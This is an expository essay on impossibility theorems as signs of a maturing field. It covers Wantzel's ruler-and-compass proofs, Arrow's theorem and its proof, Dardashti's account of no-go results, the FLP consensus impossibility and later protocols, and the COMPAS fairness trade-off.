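# Impossibility theorems and ruled-out approaches as signs of a maturing field

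## What counts as a negative result, and why it might count as progress

A negative result is a finding that a task is impossible, that a thing does not exist, or that a method does not work. Mathematicians reach such findings by proof and experimenters by measurement. Famous examples are that ruler and compass cannot square the circle, that no machine can run forever without fuel, and that no voting procedure meets a certain short list of desirable conditions (Arrow's theorem). More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, have published their own impossibility proofs and given up several approaches. People have long asked whether a field that collects negative results is maturing or stuck, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics and physics.

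### Four kinds of negative result

An impossibility theorem, which physicists call a no-go theorem, is a proof that a stated goal conflicts with a stated set of premises (the assumptions the proof needs). The Pythagoreans had one of the earliest, which shows that no length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. If one did, the diagonal divided by the side would be a fraction p/q in lowest terms, and Pythagoras's theorem would give p² = 2q². Then p would be even, so p² would be divisible by four and q would be even too, which contradicts the fraction being in lowest terms. The historian of mathematics Jesper Lützen (2019) points out in *The history of mathematical impossibility* that logic alone does not set such theorems apart, because anyone can rewrite them as positive statements. Fermat's last theorem becomes "for all positive whole numbers a, b and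 c, and all whole numbers n above 2, aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ". People prefer the negative wording because 3² + 4² = 5² had led them to expect solutions for higher powers.

A barrier result proves that a class of proof methods cannot settle a question, but leaves the question open. For centuries geometers tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate (roughly, that exactly one parallel to a given line runs through a point off it) from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century mathematicians found geometries in which the other axioms hold and the postulate fails, so no such derivation exists. This is a barrier result only for someone who wanted to know whether physical space obeys the postulate, which takes measurement to find out. Lützen's book *A History of Mathematical Impossibility* treats the episode as an impossibility theorem, which it also is if the goal was the derivation.

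An exclusion is an experimental result that rules out a hypothesis, or a range of its parameters, at a stated confidence level. For example, some theories in particle physics predict that protons decay. If experimenters watch a great many protons for years and see none decay, they have excluded lifetimes below some figure, but a theory that predicts a longer lifetime survives. *Physics and the Totalitarian Principle* (2019) discusses these theories in connection with the maxim that whatever nature allows must happen, which entered physics in the early 1960s. To anyone who accepts the maxim, a decay that never occurs suggests that a law forbids it.

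An abandoned approach is a line of work that researchers stopped pursuing, whether or not anyone showed it to fail. The astronomer Arthur Eddington held that the exact values of all the pure numbers in physics can be deduced from qualitative statements, without using any measured quantities. On that basis he proposed exactly 137 for the reciprocal of the fine-structure constant, which fixes the strength of electromagnetism, and calculated the number of particles in the universe. By 1958, the particle count was hard to take seriously because the model of the universe behind it was out of favour and physicists had discovered many particles besides the protons and electrons Eddington had counted (McConnell, *Whittaker's correlation of physics and philosophy*, 1958). These problems are a reason to abandon Eddington's approach, but they don't prove that the constants cannot be deduced from qualitative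 principles in some other way.

### What Wantzel's proof rules out

In 1837, while still an engineering student in Paris, Pierre Wantzel published a proof about two construction problems from ancient Greece. The problems are to construct the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given cube and to divide any given angle into three equal parts, using only a ruler and compass. Lützen (2009), in *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, reconstructs the argument in detail.

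Each ruler-and-compass step finds where lines and circles meet, which means solving an equation of degree at most two. A constructible length is therefore a root of the last equation in a chain of quadratics, each with coefficients built from the given lengths and the roots of earlier equations. Wantzel substituted both roots of each quadratic into the next and multiplied out, combining a chain of n equations into a single polynomial of degree 2ⁿ. His main theorem is that the irreducible polynomial for the length (the one that does not factor into lower-degree polynomials with coefficients built from the given lengths alone) also has a power of two as its degree. Doubling a cube of side a means solving x³ = 2a³. This equation is irreducible and has degree three, so no ruler-and-compass construction exists.

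Trisecting an angle leads to the equation x³ − ¾x + ¼s = 0, where s is the sine of the angle and x is the sine of one third of it. For an angle of 120°, the cubic is irreducible, so the angle cannot be trisected with straightedge and compass. For a right angle, s = 1 and x = ½ is a solution, and bisecting an angle of an equilateral triangle gives the required 30°.

Readers of impossibility theorems often confuse worst-case claims with typical-case claims. A worst-case claim is that a method fails on at least one input. A typical-case claim concerns how the method performs on most inputs, or on average. Wantzel's theorem, that no ruler-and-compass procedure trisects every angle, is a worst-case claim. The single angle of 120° is enough to establish it, even though 90° can be trisected. Determining how often trisection fails takes a further argument. The angles that ruler and compass can trisect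 form a countable set, so an angle picked at random almost certainly cannot be trisected. For other problems, the typical case may be easier than the worst case. No general procedure can determine whether any given computer program ever stops, yet plenty of programs are easy to check.

The theorem also depends on its premises, here the restriction to two instruments. The eighteenth-century historian Jean Étienne Montucla wrote, as Lützen reports, that trisection needs either a higher kind of geometry or other tools, and with other tools it is possible. So Wantzel removed only one region from the solution space, the set of approaches or hypotheses still considered possible. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, remarks that physicists love no-go theorems because they "reduce the space of theories that have to be considered", and hate them for the same reason. She adds that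 no proof is better than its assumptions. In physics, one assumption that is easy to miss is that the theorem's mathematical objects correspond to things in the world. Observation can support that assumption very strongly but can never verify it.

### A century of neglect

Hardly anyone noticed Wantzel's paper, although it appeared in Liouville's *Journal*, one of the two leading mathematical journals of the day. Most mathematicians had believed its conclusion since antiquity. In the nineteenth-century literature on the classical problems, Lützen found only one reference to the proof, in Julius Petersen's Danish doctoral thesis of 1871. Felix Klein, who lectured on the problems in 1895 and knew the history of his subject well, seems never to have heard of it. Florian Cajori wrote about the forgotten proofs in 1918, and general histories began to credit Wantzel in the 1930s. As late as 1940,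 one historian credited Ferdinand Lindemann with settling all three classical problems, though he had settled only the squaring of the circle, in 1882.

Lützen's main explanation is that mathematicians of the 1830s did not consider such a result important. Most of them still saw mathematics as finding solutions, and the solution to a construction problem was a construction. They saw a proof that none existed as a remark about mathematics, useful for telling people to stop looking. Carl Friedrich Gauss had treated his own impossibility result the same way. In 1801 he showed how to construct certain regular polygons and stated that the others could not be constructed, so that nobody would waste time on them, but he left out the proof, citing lack of space. Lützen observes that Gauss could have found room for another ten or twenty pages if he had thought the proof as important as the constructions.

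He names other causes too. Wantzel was obscure. He had come first in the entrance examinations of both the École Polytechnique and the École Normale, but he published little important work, ruined his health with overwork, coffee and opium, and died at 33. Many mathematicians also thought the impossibility was already settled. René Descartes had offered an argument for it in 1637, Montucla's widely read history presented it as proved, and Gauss's unproved announcement implied it for trisection. A French mathematical dictionary of 1838 declared all three classical problems impossible without mentioning Wantzel. In the 2019 essay, Lützen adds that the proof was needlessly complicated. It also had a gap, which Petersen's later version closed, but Lützen does not count the gap as a cause because nobody seems to have noticed it until Robin Hartshorne did around 2000.

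It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed, since the mathematicians who ignored the paper left no account of why. Lützen's best comparison is with Lindemann, whose theorem won immediate acclaim 45 years later, when attitudes had changed. But the comparison also fits the rival explanation, that people thought Wantzel's result was already known. The best-known earlier attempt to prove that the circle cannot be squared, by James Gregory, had failed to convince most mathematicians, so Lindemann's proof was clearly new. And Wantzel's simplified proof that no formula in radicals solves the general equation of the fifth degree became quite well known after a popular algebra textbook reprinted it in 1849, so by then, at least, an impossibility proof by Wantzel could find readers. Lützen is probably right that the low standing of such theorems mattered, though he ranked it above the other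 causes in his 2009 paper and simply listed it among them in his 2019 essay.

### Impossibility as an answer and as a starting point

The change in attitude began with Niels Henrik Abel, the Norwegian mathematician who proved the theorem about the fifth-degree equation in the 1820s. Abel proposed asking whether a solution exists before trying to find one. That question always has an answer, and a proof of impossibility is one of the two answers.

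By 1900 David Hilbert could treat proving a problem impossible as an established way of solving it. In *Mathematical Problems* (1900, reprinted in 2000), his address to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, he said that the parallel postulate, the squaring of the circle and the fifth-degree equation had found "fully satisfactory and rigorous solutions, although in another sense than that originally intended". The impossibility proofs showed that earlier attempts had failed because they sought the solution under insufficient hypotheses or in the wrong sense. Hilbert was also convinced, though he admitted nobody had proved it, that every definite mathematical problem must end either in an answer or in a proof that no answer is possible. Later work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in a sense refuted this, as Lützen notes, but Hilbert's acceptance of impossibility proofs as solutions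 did not depend on it.

Hilbert's example from outside mathematics was perpetual motion. Inventors had tried and failed to build a machine that runs forever, and their failures alone taught people little. Physicists then asked what relations must hold between the forces of nature if such a machine is impossible. That inquiry led them to the conservation of energy, which explained why the inventors had failed.

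In the middle of the twentieth century, Edmund Whittaker, a British mathematician and historian of physics, gave this pattern more importance. *No-way physics* (Crease, 2007) quotes his definition of a "postulate of impotence" as the conviction that "all attempts to do a certain thing, however made, are bound to fail". Examples include the impossibility of perpetual motion and the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. Whittaker regarded thermodynamics as a set of deductions from its postulates of impotence, and thought that in the distant future physicists might derive every branch of science this way, as Euclid had derived geometry from axioms. Unlike Wantzel's impossibility theorem, which has a proof that readers can check, these postulates are premises. No finite number of experiments can establish them, although McConnell reports that Whittaker took them to be convictions formed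 by countless experiments.

Hilbert and Whittaker together make most of the case that negative results mark a field's maturity. Wantzel's proof adds to it because the proof took so long to become possible. Descartes already had the central idea, that ruler and compass lead to quadratic equations while the two Greek problems lead to cubics, but he could not say precisely what "solvable by ruler and compass" meant in algebra or show that his cubics did not reduce to quadratics. Gauss clarified the translation into algebra around 1800, and the work of Joseph-Louis Lagrange and Abel on equations supplied the remaining tools. Before anyone can prove that a method fails, somebody has to define the method and the goal exactly, and a young field has usually done neither. *Demolishing prejudices to get to the foundations* (2018) goes further, arguing that the limits set by no-go results, once experiments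 have tested them, belong provisionally among the fundamental statements of physics.

Negative results, however, may only record failure. Gauss's attitude was understandable, because a warning against wasted effort is useful but leaves the original problem without a construction. Abandoned approaches are even weaker evidence of progress, because there may be no proof that they cannot work. Hossenfelder distinguishes a proof of impossibility from an argument that something is impossible in practice, and both from a long run of failed efforts, which may mean only that necessary theory or data is still missing. Researchers who mistake such a run for a real limit can make that belief self-fulfilling, because nobody works on a question that everyone believes is hopeless.

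## How an impossibility theorem is built: Arrow's theorem

Wantzel's theorem has one obvious premise, the restriction to ruler and compass. Most impossibility theorems have several, so people who accept the proof can still disagree about which premise to reject. Arrow's theorem, about how a group can turn its members' preferences into one ranking, is a good example. It has few premises, each sounds reasonable, and the proof only requires keeping careful track of who prefers what.

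### Condorcet's cycle

The theorem grew out of a puzzle that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Three voters rank three options as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose the group settles each pair of options by majority vote. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. A should then beat C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so the group has no coherent ranking even though each voter has one. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer a different one.

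In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow found the same pattern in recent sessions of the US Congress, where the options were no federal aid to education, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Condorcet and several later writers studied the properties of particular voting methods. Arrow instead wrote down the properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. An answer to that question also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, whereas a survey can only show that the methods it examines fail.

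### The five premises

Let xRᵢy mean that voter i ranks x at least as high as y, and let xPᵢy mean that voter i strictly prefers x to y. R and P without a subscript describe the social ranking, which a rule f works out from the list of individual rankings (R₁, …, Rₙ). Arrow restated his conditions in 1963, and textbooks have since settled on this form:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule f gives a result for every possible list (R₁, …, Rₙ).
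- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. For all x, y and z, either xRy or yRx (or both), and if xRy and yRz, then xRz.
- *Weak Pareto.* A unanimous strict preference carries over to the group. If xPᵢy for every i, then xPy.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The social ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x and y. If two lists agree, voter by voter, about x and y, then f orders x and y the same way for both lists.
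- *Nondictatorship.* Nobody gets their way on every pair regardless of the others. There is no i such that, for all x and y and every list, xPᵢy implies xPy.

Independence is the hardest of these to grasp. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after the polls close. He argued that the choice among the surviving candidates should not depend on where voters ranked the dead one. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that the condition concerns what happens when preferences change, and a candidate's death need not change anyone's preferences.

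Arrow's other example, slightly altered here, uses a points system common in clubs. With four candidates, a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on. Suppose two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Then x scores 10 and z scores 8. Now suppose the first two voters move y from second place to last. Candidate x still scores 10, but z now scores 10 too. No voter has changed how they rank x against z, yet the two are now tied, so the points system violates independence.

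Rules that satisfy four of the five conditions are easy to find. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering, and the points system fails only independence. A rule that copies voter 1's ranking fails only nondictatorship. A ranking fixed by custom or a religious code, whatever the voters want, fails only Pareto. Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options and a finite number of voters, no rule satisfies all five.

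### The proof

The social choice theorist Cato notes that most published proofs of Arrow's theorem use the same two steps, expansion and contraction. Both concern the power of groups of voters over the social ranking. A group is *decisive* over x against y if x ranks above y socially whenever every member prefers x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. A group *prevails* on x against y if x ranks above y socially whenever every member prefers x to y and every outsider prefers y to x. Prevailing is the weaker power because it covers only the case where all outsiders disagree with the group.

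**Expansion.** A group that prevails on a single pair is decisive over every pair. Suppose group G prevails on x against y, and take any third option z. Let every member of G rank x above y and y above z. Let every outsider rank y above both x and z, and order x and z in any way. Unrestricted domain guarantees that f gives a result for this list.

1. G prevails on x against y, so xPy.
2. Everyone prefers y to z, so Pareto gives yPz.
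3. Social ordering then gives xPz.
4. The outsiders' views on x and z could have been anything. By independence, nothing else in the list matters to the social ranking of x and z. So x comes above z whenever the members of G prefer x to z, which makes G decisive over x against z.

The same argument, with the options rearranged, covers other pairs. To go from x against z to y against z, for example, the members of G rank y first, x second and z third, while the outsiders rank both y and z above x. Repeating the argument gives y against x, z against x, z against y and finally x against y again. Any additional option can take the place of z.

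The **contraction** step shows that a decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. The proof splits such a group G into two parts, G₁ and G₂, with at least one voter in each. *Lecture Notes, May 23, 2011* (2011) begins this step with "By Unrestricted Domain, we get to choose our example", and the useful example is Condorcet's cycle.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
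|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | x | y | z |
| G₂ | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

All of G prefers y to z, so yPz. Since the social preference is an ordering, either xRy or yPx. If xRy, then xPz follows from yPz. But G₁ prefers x to z and everybody else prefers z to x, so by independence G₁ prevails on x against z, and by expansion it is decisive over every pair. If instead yPx, then only G₂ prefers y to x, so by the same reasoning G₂ is decisive over every pair.

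The last step of the proof starts with the group of all voters, which is decisive by Pareto. Contraction yields a smaller decisive group, and because the number of voters is finite, repeating it eventually leaves a single voter who is decisive over every pair. That voter is a dictator, which contradicts nondictatorship.

Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that the expansion step needs only the transitivity of strict social preference (from xPy and yPz to xPz). The contraction step needs full transitivity, because it has to handle the case in which x and y tie.

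Arrow's theorem also assumes a finite number of voters, though this is not one of the five conditions. Grossi's (2021) proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* shows where the assumption is used. He shows that the decisive groups behave as "large" sets should. The set of all voters is large, a set is large exactly when its complement is not, and the overlap of two large sets is large. If there are finitely many voters, one can keep taking overlaps until only one voter, the dictator, remains, but with infinitely many voters this process need not end.

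Arrow's 1950 paper has a shorter ending for the case of two voters. He first shows that whenever the two disagree about a pair, the social ranking must tie that pair, because otherwise the voter who got their way would be a dictator. Suppose voter 1 ranks x, y, z and voter 2 ranks z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so the social ranking puts x above y. They disagree about y and z, so those two tie, and x must rank above z. But the voters also disagree about x and z, so x and z must tie, which contradicts x ranking above z.

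Mathematicians still look for new proofs of the theorem. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) builds lists of voters' rankings on which a rule would have to produce a cycle. *Dictatorial profiles* (2026) starts from lists where the social ranking matches one voter's and no voter with a different ranking could change the result by changing their own. A rule is a dictatorship exactly when every list is of this kind. None of this work has changed the theorem, and since 1950 people have mostly argued about its premises.

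### Dardashti's scheme

In *No-Go Theorems* (2021), the philosopher of science Dardashti gives a general account of how impossibility, or no-go, results are built. Theorists start with a goal G, state physical assumptions P, represent them in a mathematical structure M, and work within a framework F, which may be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a model. Sometimes they also hold background assumptions B, which have strong independent support but aren't used in the derivation. A no-go result is a contradiction between what follows from P, M and F and either G or B. When the contradiction is with B, theorists may still be able to reach the goal, but only by giving up something they were surer of.

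Dardashti takes his cases from physics. Applying the scheme to Arrow's theorem requires replacing "physical" with "substantive", because Arrow's conditions, which he called value judgments, concern how groups ought to decide.

The goal G is a rule that derives a social ranking from individual ones. Unrestricted domain, Pareto and independence belong in P. Nondictatorship fits best in B, because the derivation doesn't use it until the last line. Some rules satisfy the other four conditions, and Grossi remarks that one can read the theorem as characterising these rules as the dictatorships. So the goal is attainable, but only by accepting a dictatorship, which nearly everyone refuses to do.

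Even the nondictatorship condition excludes more than its name suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and always adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. Whatever Zelig strictly prefers, a second member prefers too, so he is always on the winning side. That makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he is a follower and the committee is democratic. The definition comes closer to the ordinary meaning only when the domain is unrestricted, because the dictator then sometimes wins against everyone else.

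M also includes the requirement of a social ordering, which Arrow did not list among his numbered conditions. He built it into his definition of a "social welfare function", his name for the rule f, so a reader who looked only at the list for assumptions to question would have missed it. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that the requirement transferred a property of individual choice to groups. Arrow replied in 1963 that without transitivity a group's choice could depend on the order in which it considered the options. Charles Plott later showed that a weaker condition is enough to prevent this. But adopting the weaker condition gains little that anyone would want, because Allan Gibbard proved that the only rules it adds give each member of some group a veto.

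Another part of M is the decision to represent preferences as rankings. A ranking shows that a voter prefers x to y, but not by how much. If two people slightly prefer x and a third would be ruined by it, the rule receives the same information as when all three care equally. Arrow left out strength of preference because he held that one person's utility can't be meaningfully compared with another's, so a rule could not use such information. That is a substantive claim about people, and someone who rejects it has grounds to change the mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Arrow also overlooked another kind of input, grades that voters give to each option.

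Arrow's framework F has a fixed set of voters and a fixed set of options, and it requires a single rule, chosen before anyone knows the preferences. Even with three voters and three options, the rule must cover 2,197 different lists of rankings, since each voter can rank the options in 13 ways, counting ties. In 1952 Ian Little objected to the requirement that the results for different lists be consistent with each other. If people's tastes change, he wrote, "We have, so to speak, a new world and a new order", and he saw no need for the new order to resemble the old one.

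This looks like an objection to F, and economists at first took it as a case for studying one list at a time. Amartya Sen and others have argued that Little was really objecting to independence, the condition that ties the results for different lists together, and not to the number of lists. If so, a theorist can meet the objection within Arrow's framework by dropping that condition. Dardashti admits that the elements of his scheme depend on one another and have vague boundaries. The boundary matters here because whether the objection is to F or to independence affects what a theorist would have to change.

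### What follows from the contradiction

Dardashti draws five lessons from his analysis. First, no-go theorems have a more complex structure than people usually state. Second, the theorem leaves open which element to give up, and third, no single conclusion therefore follows from it. Fourth, the mathematical structure deserves more attention than it gets. Fifth, a no-go theorem is best understood, at first, as a "go theorem" that shows which changes might still make the goal reachable.

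People who accept every line of Arrow's proof can still disagree about which element to give up. Arrow kept everything except unrestricted domain and proposed to look for cases in which people's values are known in advance to be similar enough. He conceded in a footnote that the requirement of collective rationality might be disputed, but thought dropping it would have such radical consequences that it was worth exploring what follows from keeping it. Buchanan attacked that requirement. Little refused to link the results for different preferences. The political scientist William Riker gave up the goal, and concluded in 1982 that democracy, in the sense of government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion.

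Dardashti's analysis counts most against Riker's conclusion. To infer that a goal is impossible, one has to be certain of everything else in the theorem, and people seldom are. Arrow himself called his result the "Possibility Theorem", which suits the "go" reading better than the name used now.

The lesson about mathematics needs more care when applied outside physics. Dardashti argues that experiments can strongly support physical assumptions but give only limited access to the choice of mathematical structure. Nobody can work through the alternatives one by one either, because the space of all mathematical structures has no clear definition. His main example is a 1967 theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula, which physicists eventually got around with a more general kind of algebra. He thinks the framework gets even less scrutiny, partly because theorists choose it for convenience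 and partly because it is hard to say what denying a framework would mean.

The contrast is weaker in Arrow's case. His substantive premises are value judgments with no experimental support, so they are as open to challenge as the mathematics. The use of rankings has not been overlooked either, since Arrow argued for it openly and Sen later extended the mathematics to include strengths of preference. Dardashti's description better fits the features that look like minor technical details, such as the finite number of voters.

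### One theorem, two readers

People also read a theorem differently depending on why they wanted the goal it rules out. According to Dardashti, a goal may come from an observation that existing theory cannot explain, a view about what the world is like, the past success of similar projects, or a practical need. In the 1960s, some physicists wanted to combine two kinds of symmetry to explain why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass. Others wanted the same combination because unification had worked well in physics before. The mass difference stopped being a reason once physicists learned that both particles consist of quarks. After that, the theorems against combining the symmetries no longer mattered to anyone who had cared only about the mass difference, but they were still an obstacle for those who wanted unification.

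Arrow wanted a social ranking for use in welfare economics. His example is the removal of an excise tax. Economists could show that abolishing the tax and suitably redistributing income would make everyone better off, but many different redistributions would do that, and society needs a principle for choosing among them. That principle must rank all the possible outcomes. Arrow said that if no acceptable ranking exists, much of the preliminary work in the welfare economics of his day was pointless.

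A club electing a treasurer, by contrast, needs only a winner, not a full ranking. Dardashti points out that even if achieving G would also achieve some lesser goal G′, a proof that G conflicts with the premises does not show that G′ does. A full ranking would give the club its treasurer, but the club may be able to choose one without it, so Arrow's theorem does not settle whether the club's task is possible.

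Rules for choosing a winner have their own impossibility theorems, with different premises. Grossi states one for two voters and two candidates. No rule can treat the voters alike, treat the candidates alike and always pick a single winner, because when the two voters disagree, any pick favours one of them. Tossing a coin would avoid the problem, but Grossi's definition of a rule excludes it.

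## What researchers do after an impossibility theorem

Researchers who still want the goal after an impossibility theorem can change one of its premises and find out what becomes possible. Arrow himself chose to give up unrestricted domain. The Scottish economist Duncan Black had published a result for a restricted domain in 1948, two years before Arrow's paper.

### Narrower preferences or richer information

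Black considered options that lie on a line, such as sums of money. He assumed that each voter has a favourite point and prefers the nearer of any two options on the same side of it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Black proved that with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote.

Suppose the five members of a library committee favour annual budgets of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £50,000 and £90,000. The median, £30,000, would get at least three of the five votes against any other budget. The members who favour £30,000, £50,000 and £90,000 would vote for it over any smaller budget, and those who favour £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000 would vote for it over any larger one. If the member who wants £90,000 asked for £900,000 instead, the result would be the same.

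Single-peaked preferences also prevent Condorcet's cycle, in which each of the three options is somebody's last choice. When the options are arranged on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last.

Arrow's example from Congress shows how easily the condition fails. The three options for federal aid to education can be ordered by spending: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. But if the majority preferences formed a cycle, some members must have ranked the middle option last. A supporter of parochial schools might do so because they preferred no programme to one that left those schools out. The condition also helps little when voters decide two issues together, such as the library's budget and its opening hours, because then there is usually no proposal that beats all the others.

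Amartya Sen kept unrestricted domain and gave the rule more information. Suppose option x gives three people welfare levels of 6, 6 and 0, and option y gives them 5, 5 and 9. A majority prefers x, but total welfare is 12 under x and 19 under y. Comparing these totals makes sense only if a unit of welfare is the same size for everyone. If nothing fixes the third person's scale, one could just as well record that person's levels as 0 and 0.9, and x would win by 12 to 10.9. In 1970 Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds when the rule uses strengths of preference without a common scale.

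With a common scale, adding up welfare satisfies the counterparts of all Arrow's conditions. The sum ranks every option, respects unanimity, uses only the welfare levels under the two options being compared, and lets nobody dictate the result. Some other rules need only a weaker kind of comparison. If we can say who is worse off than whom, but not by how much, we can rank options by the welfare of the worst-off person and break ties by that of the next worst-off. That rule also favours y, under which nobody falls below 5.

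Arrow's impossibility result no longer follows if we accept comparisons of welfare between people, which Arrow did not. Sen's reply, which relies on such comparisons, works better for welfare economics than for elections. An official can try to estimate how a tax affects different households, but a voter who reports strengths of preference on a ballot has an incentive to exaggerate them.

### Agreement among machines that may crash

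In distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many networked machines, researchers responded to an impossibility theorem mostly by changing their model of the network. The theorem concerns getting the machines to agree on a value. For example, when a transaction involves several databases, either all of them must record it or all must discard it, even if one crashes halfway through.

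Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published the theorem in April 1985, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. They assumed that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and that at most one machine stops working. They also assumed that a message can take arbitrarily long to arrive, that machines run at unknown speeds and that they have no synchronised clocks. A time-out therefore cannot show whether a silent machine is dead or only slow. Finally, they assumed that each machine runs a deterministic program, so its state and the message it receives determine what it does next.

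The protocol has to meet only weak requirements. Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1, and some machine must eventually decide on one of these values. No two machines may decide differently, and both outcomes must be possible, which rules out a protocol that always picks 0. Even so, every protocol that meets the last two requirements has a possible run in which no machine ever decides.

The proof follows the state of the whole system and asks whether both outcomes are still reachable. If they are, the state is *bivalent*.

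1. *Some starting state is bivalent.* Suppose instead that the machines' starting values always settled the outcome. One can turn any set of starting values into any other by changing one machine's value at a time, so somewhere a single change, at machine p, flips the outcome from 0 to 1. Now let p stay silent from the start. The others must decide without it, since p might be dead, and they behave identically whichever value p holds. The outcome is then the same in both cases, which is a contradiction.
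2. *The system can receive any waiting message and still be bivalent.* Suppose a message m is waiting for machine p, and that delivering m, now or after any delay, always settles the outcome. Then there are two states, one step apart, such that delivering m in one leads to 0 and delivering it in the other leads to 1. If the step between them belongs to a different machine, it makes no difference whether that step or the delivery comes first, so a single state would be settled on both 0 and 1. If the step belongs to p, let p go silent. The others must decide without it. But p may only be slow, and when it resumes, either outcome is still reachable after a decision.
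3. *The run never ends.* Start in a bivalent state and serve the machines in turn, delivering each one's oldest message after whatever other steps keep the state bivalent. Every machine keeps working and every message arrives, but no machine ever decides.

No machine crashes in that run. The possibility of a crash is enough, because it means the machines must be able to decide even if any one of them is missing.

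According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the theorem settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years, and the paper that proved it later won the Dijkstra award for influential work. The theorem is a worst-case claim. It proves that a bad run exists but doesn't give its probability. Fischer and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that consensus problems might still be solvable in practice. They called for more realistic assumptions about timing and for weaker requirements, such as termination with probability 1.

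Their paper already contained one positive result. If a majority of the machines are alive at the start and none dies later, a protocol can guarantee agreement even without advance information about which machines are dead. Each machine waits for messages from enough others to make up a majority, then the machines exchange lists of the senders. They all use these lists to identify the same core group and apply a fixed rule to its starting values. So the difficulty comes from machines that die while the protocol is running.

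Others soon took up the suggestion about probability. The three researchers first presented their theorem at a conference in March 1983, and that August Michael Ben-Or presented a protocol that uses coin tosses. In each round, every machine sends out its current value and waits for as many replies as it can count on. If a machine finds that more than half of all the machines hold the same value, it proposes that value to the rest. Two different values can't both have a majority, so all proposals in a round agree. A machine that receives a proposal adopts the proposed value, and it decides on that value if it receives more proposals than the number of machines that can crash. A machine that receives no proposals tosses a coin to choose its next value.

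Eventually enough coins come up the same way to produce a majority. An endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero. The protocol works as long as fewer than half the machines crash, although with many machines the expected number of rounds can be enormous. *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* appeared in the same journal in October 1985, and by then the impossibility was already background that a paper on new protocols would cite.

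Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer changed the timing assumption instead. In their 1988 model of partial synchrony, either limits on message delay exist but nobody knows them, or the limits hold only after some unknown moment. Their protocols never produce disagreement, however badly the network performs, and they reach a decision once the limits hold. A system that uses such a protocol may stall during network problems, but it doesn't record a transaction in one database and discard it in another.

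In the 1990s Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg asked how much information about crashes the machines need to reach agreement. They gave each machine a *failure detector*, a component that lists the machines it suspects of having crashed and may be wrong. If a majority of machines survive, they can agree as long as the detectors eventually suspect every crashed machine and eventually stop suspecting at least one working machine. Earlier errors only delay the decision. Since such detectors make agreement possible, the 1985 theorem implies that nobody can build them for a fully asynchronous network. Chandra and Toueg reduced a general question about timing to a precise question about detectors, which engineers approximate with time-outs.

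### Equal error rates and unequal base rates

Many US courts use statistical tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that one of them, COMPAS, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates.

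The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend. In a group of N people:

- The tool correctly rates pN(1 − FNR) people high-risk.
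- These people make up a share PPV of everyone rated high-risk, so the number of false alarms is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

A tool might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If half of the first group reoffends, the tool correctly flags 350 people and wrongly flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, for a false positive rate of 0.30. If 30% of the second group reoffends, it correctly flags 210 people and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 who do not, for a rate of 0.13. When the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

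The data Chouldechova used covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, the identity would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended.

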